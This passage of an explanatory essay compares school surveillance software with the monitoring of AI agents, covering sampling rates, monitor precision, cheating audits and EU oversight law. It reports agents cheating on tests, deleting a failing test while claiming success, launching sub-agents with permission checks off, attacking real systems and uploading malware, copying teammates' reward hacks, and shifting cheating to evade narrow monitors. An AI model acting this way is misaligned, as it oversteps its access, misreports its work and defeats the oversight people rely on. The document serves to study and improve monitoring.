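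The method protects privacy only partly, because a model still reads every conversation in the sample and a summary can reveal an unusual detail. It also misses the rarest dangers by design, since the minimum group size removes cases such as one person planning to attack one school. If the analysis did detect someone in immediate danger, nobody could help, because the system would already have discarded the information needed to find them. A company that relied on this method alone could improve its answers to people who mention suicide, but it could not notify a trusted contact.

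## Monitoring AI systems themselves

AI companies also monitor their own systems, using a process much like a school's. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files and searching the web. A second model reads the record of those actions, often together with the agent's written reasoning, and flags signs of cheating, sabotage or disregard for the rules. People read a small share of what it flags. Live monitors can block an action before it takes effect, while offline monitors read the record afterwards.

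Companies usually combine several kinds of monitoring. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed informal monitoring during ordinary use, automated offline monitoring of its coding agent, checks on proposed code changes, and general security monitoring.

### How much the monitors read

The most detailed public figures on monitoring volume come from Anthropic's risk report covering February to July 2026. A commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the share of the company's internal traffic that two offline monitors read.

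| Internal traffic | Share read |
|---|---|
| Reasoning from common agent set-ups | All |
| Other reasoning that involves tools | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic that involves tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second automated stage discards likely false alarms, and researchers read the remaining records, about 50 a week. At half an hour each, that takes 25 hours, less than one full-time job. Like a school district's count of alerts, this figure measures workload, not accuracy.

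School software scans everything on an account, but a monitor that only samples traffic will miss most cases, however accurate it is. If it reads 0.2% of the traffic and flags 90% of the misbehaviour it reads, it finds 0.18% of all misbehaviour. A behaviour would have to occur about 350 times for the monitor to have an even chance of reading at least one case. Sampling is therefore reasonable for studying common misbehaviour but unlikely to catch a rare disaster. According to the commentary, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

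Some AI activity isn't monitored at all. An Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent launched other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no record to confirm this.

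A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that switched off the filters and the log of flags on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people used, from May 2025 to April 2026. These filters monitored people rather than AI agents, but a broken monitor of agents would also produce no flags, just as a working one would if the agents behaved perfectly. A few planted test messages each day would probably have revealed the fault at once.

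### What cheating rates do to precision

The best current comparison of how often different agents misbehave in the same test is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

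Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 runs by each of the three, with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate for each. The monitor is hypothetical, but the cheating rates are from Gray Swan.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 80 | 410 | 5,090 |
| Cheating flagged | 72 | 369 | 4,581 |
| Cheating missed | 8 | 41 | 509 |
| Honest runs flagged | 198 | 192 | 98 |
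| Precision | 27% | 66% | 98% |

Reviewers spend a larger share of their time on false alarms when the agent is better behaved. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the share is almost three-quarters, assuming each flag takes equally long to review. The monitor's false-positive rate would have to be about 130 times lower for it to be as precise with Astra as it is with Grok (98%). A company that makes its agents safer should expect its monitoring to look less accurate, and shouldn't take that as a reason to switch it off.

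The cheating rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, had a measured rate of 4.1%, but Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The same monitor's precision would be 35% at the bottom of that range and 79% at the top. These rates also come from test scenarios, and rates in ordinary use can be quite different.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, used a language model to search 8,600 real coding sessions for agents that oversold their success or weakened the checks on their work without permission. In a public collection of sessions, it found severe overselling in 1.8% and severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%. The invented monitor's precision would be about 47% at a base rate of 1.9% and 4% at 0.1%.

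Zhang's results also suggest that a judge can raise far fewer false alarms than the invented monitor. The judge marked 0.0% of 3,671 sessions as severe evasion, which means at most one session after rounding. If it had wrongly marked even 0.2% of harmless sessions, it would have marked about seven. But the judge was designed to avoid false positives in severe cases, and such a strict standard usually lowers recall.

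Audits of the same test can produce very different base rates. NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. In a later audit of 22 models on Cybench tasks, *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found cheating in 37.1% of *successful* attempts. Since 41.5% of attempts succeeded, cheating produced a success in about 15% of all attempts, roughly 50 times NIST's rate. The models and settings differed, so cases NIST missed may explain only part of the gap. Still, a developer that relied on the lower figure would badly misjudge how many of its monitor's flags were likely to be right.

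Agents can also copy misbehaviour from one another, so the base rate can change within a single project. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The invented monitor would have a precision of 97% for the first group and 48% for the second. Once a monitor confirms one case, it makes sense to lower the threshold for agents that could have seen it.

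### Problems shared with schools

Human review is scarce for agents too. In one investigation, described below, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. The first stage flagged 9.2 million. People would have needed more than 30,000 hours to read them at 12 seconds each, the time Gaggle's contractors had per item, so Anthropic used Claude instead. Twelve seconds would also hardly be enough to review a transcript, since the runs that turned out to matter each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

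Agents can also act faster than people can follow. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a test. According to The Decoder, they took about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds, and OpenAI needed at least a week to realise its own models were responsible. If a reviewer had read flags the next morning, as many school counsellors do, the agents would have taken thousands more actions by then.

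Labels can repeat their makers' mistakes in AI monitoring, as they can at Gaggle. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false positives, then used examples of cheating found by hand to estimate how much it missed. If people had overlooked some type of cheating, the examples would lack it and the estimate of misses would be too low. AISI therefore describes its cheating rates as lower bounds. The rates were still substantial, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report.

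NIST had people confirm each successful cheat that its own tool detected, and warns that the tool may still have missed some. Reviewing only the flagged cases removes false alarms from the count but doesn't add missed cases, so it tends to make an agent look better behaved than it is.

Errors may also affect some users of agents more than others. A security researcher who tests her own company's defences will set off more alarms than an accountant, much as students at Vancouver's arts school set off more than students at other schools. A monitor that works well on English records may do worse on Arabic ones. Developers don't seem to publish false-alarm rates by language or type of user, although they could measure them more easily than a school can, for example by giving an agent the same harmless tasks in 20 languages and counting the flags.

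As in schools, the response should depend on how certain the evidence is. Pausing an agent and asking its user to confirm the next step is a mild response. At a precision of 27%, there are about 2.8 false alarms for each correct flag, so pausing on every flag is worthwhile if the benefit of stopping one real case outweighs the harm of 2.8 needless pauses. It easily does when the next step would delete a database. Shutting an agent down halfway through a change to that database needs stronger evidence, because the interruption itself might do damage.

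Schools can often learn a lot by talking to a student, but questioning an agent is less useful. AISI found that models didn't consistently acknowledge attempts to cheat when asked, and described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Rejecting one agent's cheat also doesn't always stop others from cheating. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, so a developer may have to remove the cheat from the shared record before other agents see it.

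### Pausing, rerunning and planting cases

Developers can rerun an AI agent's task with one detail changed to see whether the outcome differs, whereas a school can't repeat a student's bad week to see whether she would still have been in danger. Anthropic ran such tests after finding four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

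In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python programs, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers restarted it from points in the record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model mostly continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

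In another incident, an internal research model stopped attacking once it recognised that its target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns. The single record of good behaviour had made the model seem safer than it was. When a school closes an alert because a student turned out to be fine, it also has only a single record.

Anthropic then tested its monitors on the known incidents and reports that its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three main incidents. A new offline monitor that reads the agent's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it wrongly classified the environment as simulated, as the agent had. A school reviewer would make a similar mistake by closing an alert because the student says she is fine.

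Three or four incidents are too few to measure recall. If a monitor catches two out of three, its true recall could be from about 9% to 99%, with 95% confidence. The scan of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again and no others as severe, but its recall could still be as low as 40%. An earlier, narrower search had missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts.

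Planted cases can show what human reviewers miss, and they would also give a much better estimate of how often monitors miss misbehaviour. If developers insert 300 examples of known misbehaviour into ordinary records and the monitor misses 30, its miss rate is 10%, with a range of roughly 7% to 14%. This test requires no access to children's private writing, and no child goes without help because of a miss.

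Planted cases still cover only the situations that testers thought of. Anthropic acknowledges that its testing before release had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. When the company built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the company is cautious about what the result means for real systems.

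### Hidden behaviour and users' data

A system trained against its monitor may learn to hide misbehaviour rather than stop, somewhat as students who know about the software take their worries to their own phones. In both cases the monitor misses more, but the misses are harder to investigate with an AI agent than with a student, because a counsellor can later ask a student where she wrote about a crisis and will often get an honest answer. Most students who leave the monitored account also do so innocently, because they want some privacy.

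Telling an agent not to cheat can also change how it cheats. Kouremetis found that the strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure. A monitor that checked only web searches would have made the instructions look more effective than they were.

Although an AI agent has no private life to protect, monitoring it can expose its user's. To check whether an agent handled someone's email properly, a reviewer may have to read the email, including messages from people who never agreed to the monitoring. A coding agent's record can contain trade secrets or customers' details. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, including for customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing.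 Anthropic correctly argues that some attacks look harmless in any single request and become visible only across many. A school would give the same reason for storing old alerts.

Developers can reduce the intrusion by having a model read first and showing reviewers only the actions around a flag, with the option to open more. The same compromise would work for Gaggle's contractors.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

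Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The category includes systems that sort job applicants, score exams or assess creditworthiness, so it would probably cover an agent that shortlists candidates but usually not a coding agent at a software company. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

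Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Schools and hospitals provide some evidence of how hard each of these things is to do.

| The overseer should be able to | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and spot malfunctions | Lawrence had no audit of Gaggle's errors to give its staff |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when suggestions contained errors |
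| Interpret the output correctly | Mental health staff in Lawrence received alerts without any training |
| Ignore, override or reverse the output | A Gaggle moderator knew she could lose her job over a misjudgement |
| Stop the system safely | Schools offer little evidence, since switching off an alert system isn't dangerous in the same way |

A company could meet most of these requirements on paper with a training course, a manual and a stop button. Meeting them in practice looks achievable when a trained person handles a few important decisions a day and has the authority to disagree, but doubtful when one person approves hundreds of outputs an hour. Resisting automation bias is much harder than being aware of it, and Article 14 sets no maximum number of cases per reviewer.

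The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This is closer to double reading in breast screening than to Gaggle's two-stage review.

The word "effectively" gives regulators something to measure. They could ask a company to plant wrong outputs among the real ones and report how many its overseers catch. Gaggle's contractors might have done badly on such a test, but the company and its customers would have learned whether the hourly quota was reasonable.

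### The case against the comparison

Most of the damage from school monitoring falls on the students being watched, who can be outed to their parents or taken from home by police. AI agents don't face these harms. A false alarm about an agent mainly wastes a reviewer's time and delays a user, so a developer can accept many more false alarms for each real case than a school can, provided it has the capacity to review them. Much of the school evidence supports restraint, but a developer that copied this restraint would set its thresholds for flagging agents far too high.

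Reviewers also work with different evidence when they monitor an AI agent. A student's sentence is only a clue to how she feels, whereas an agent's command may be the harmful act itself. Zhang describes an agent that said it had converted a set of software tests when it had deleted one that kept failing, which anyone can confirm by checking the files. An agent's motives are harder to establish. Anthropic's researchers had the complete transcripts both times they assessed the first three hacking incidents, but their interpretation changed. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because Claude had so often written that the internet was a simulation. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour reckless.

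The shortage of reviewers may also matter less for AI systems, because Claude could read 9.2 million transcripts, while a school has no such substitute for a counsellor. This weakens the comparison for the first stages of review. But a model can repeat the same wrong conclusion in every record it reads, whereas tired contractors make different mistakes. Someone still has to decide what to do about the cases that remain.

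A more worrying difference is that agents are improving quickly. AISI warns that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect, and that its mix of manual review and automated monitoring may become less effective. Gaggle's reviewers struggled with pace, context and training, but they could understand nearly all the messages, which were mostly in ordinary language. Their experience can't show how well people would oversee an agent whose work is too difficult for them to follow.
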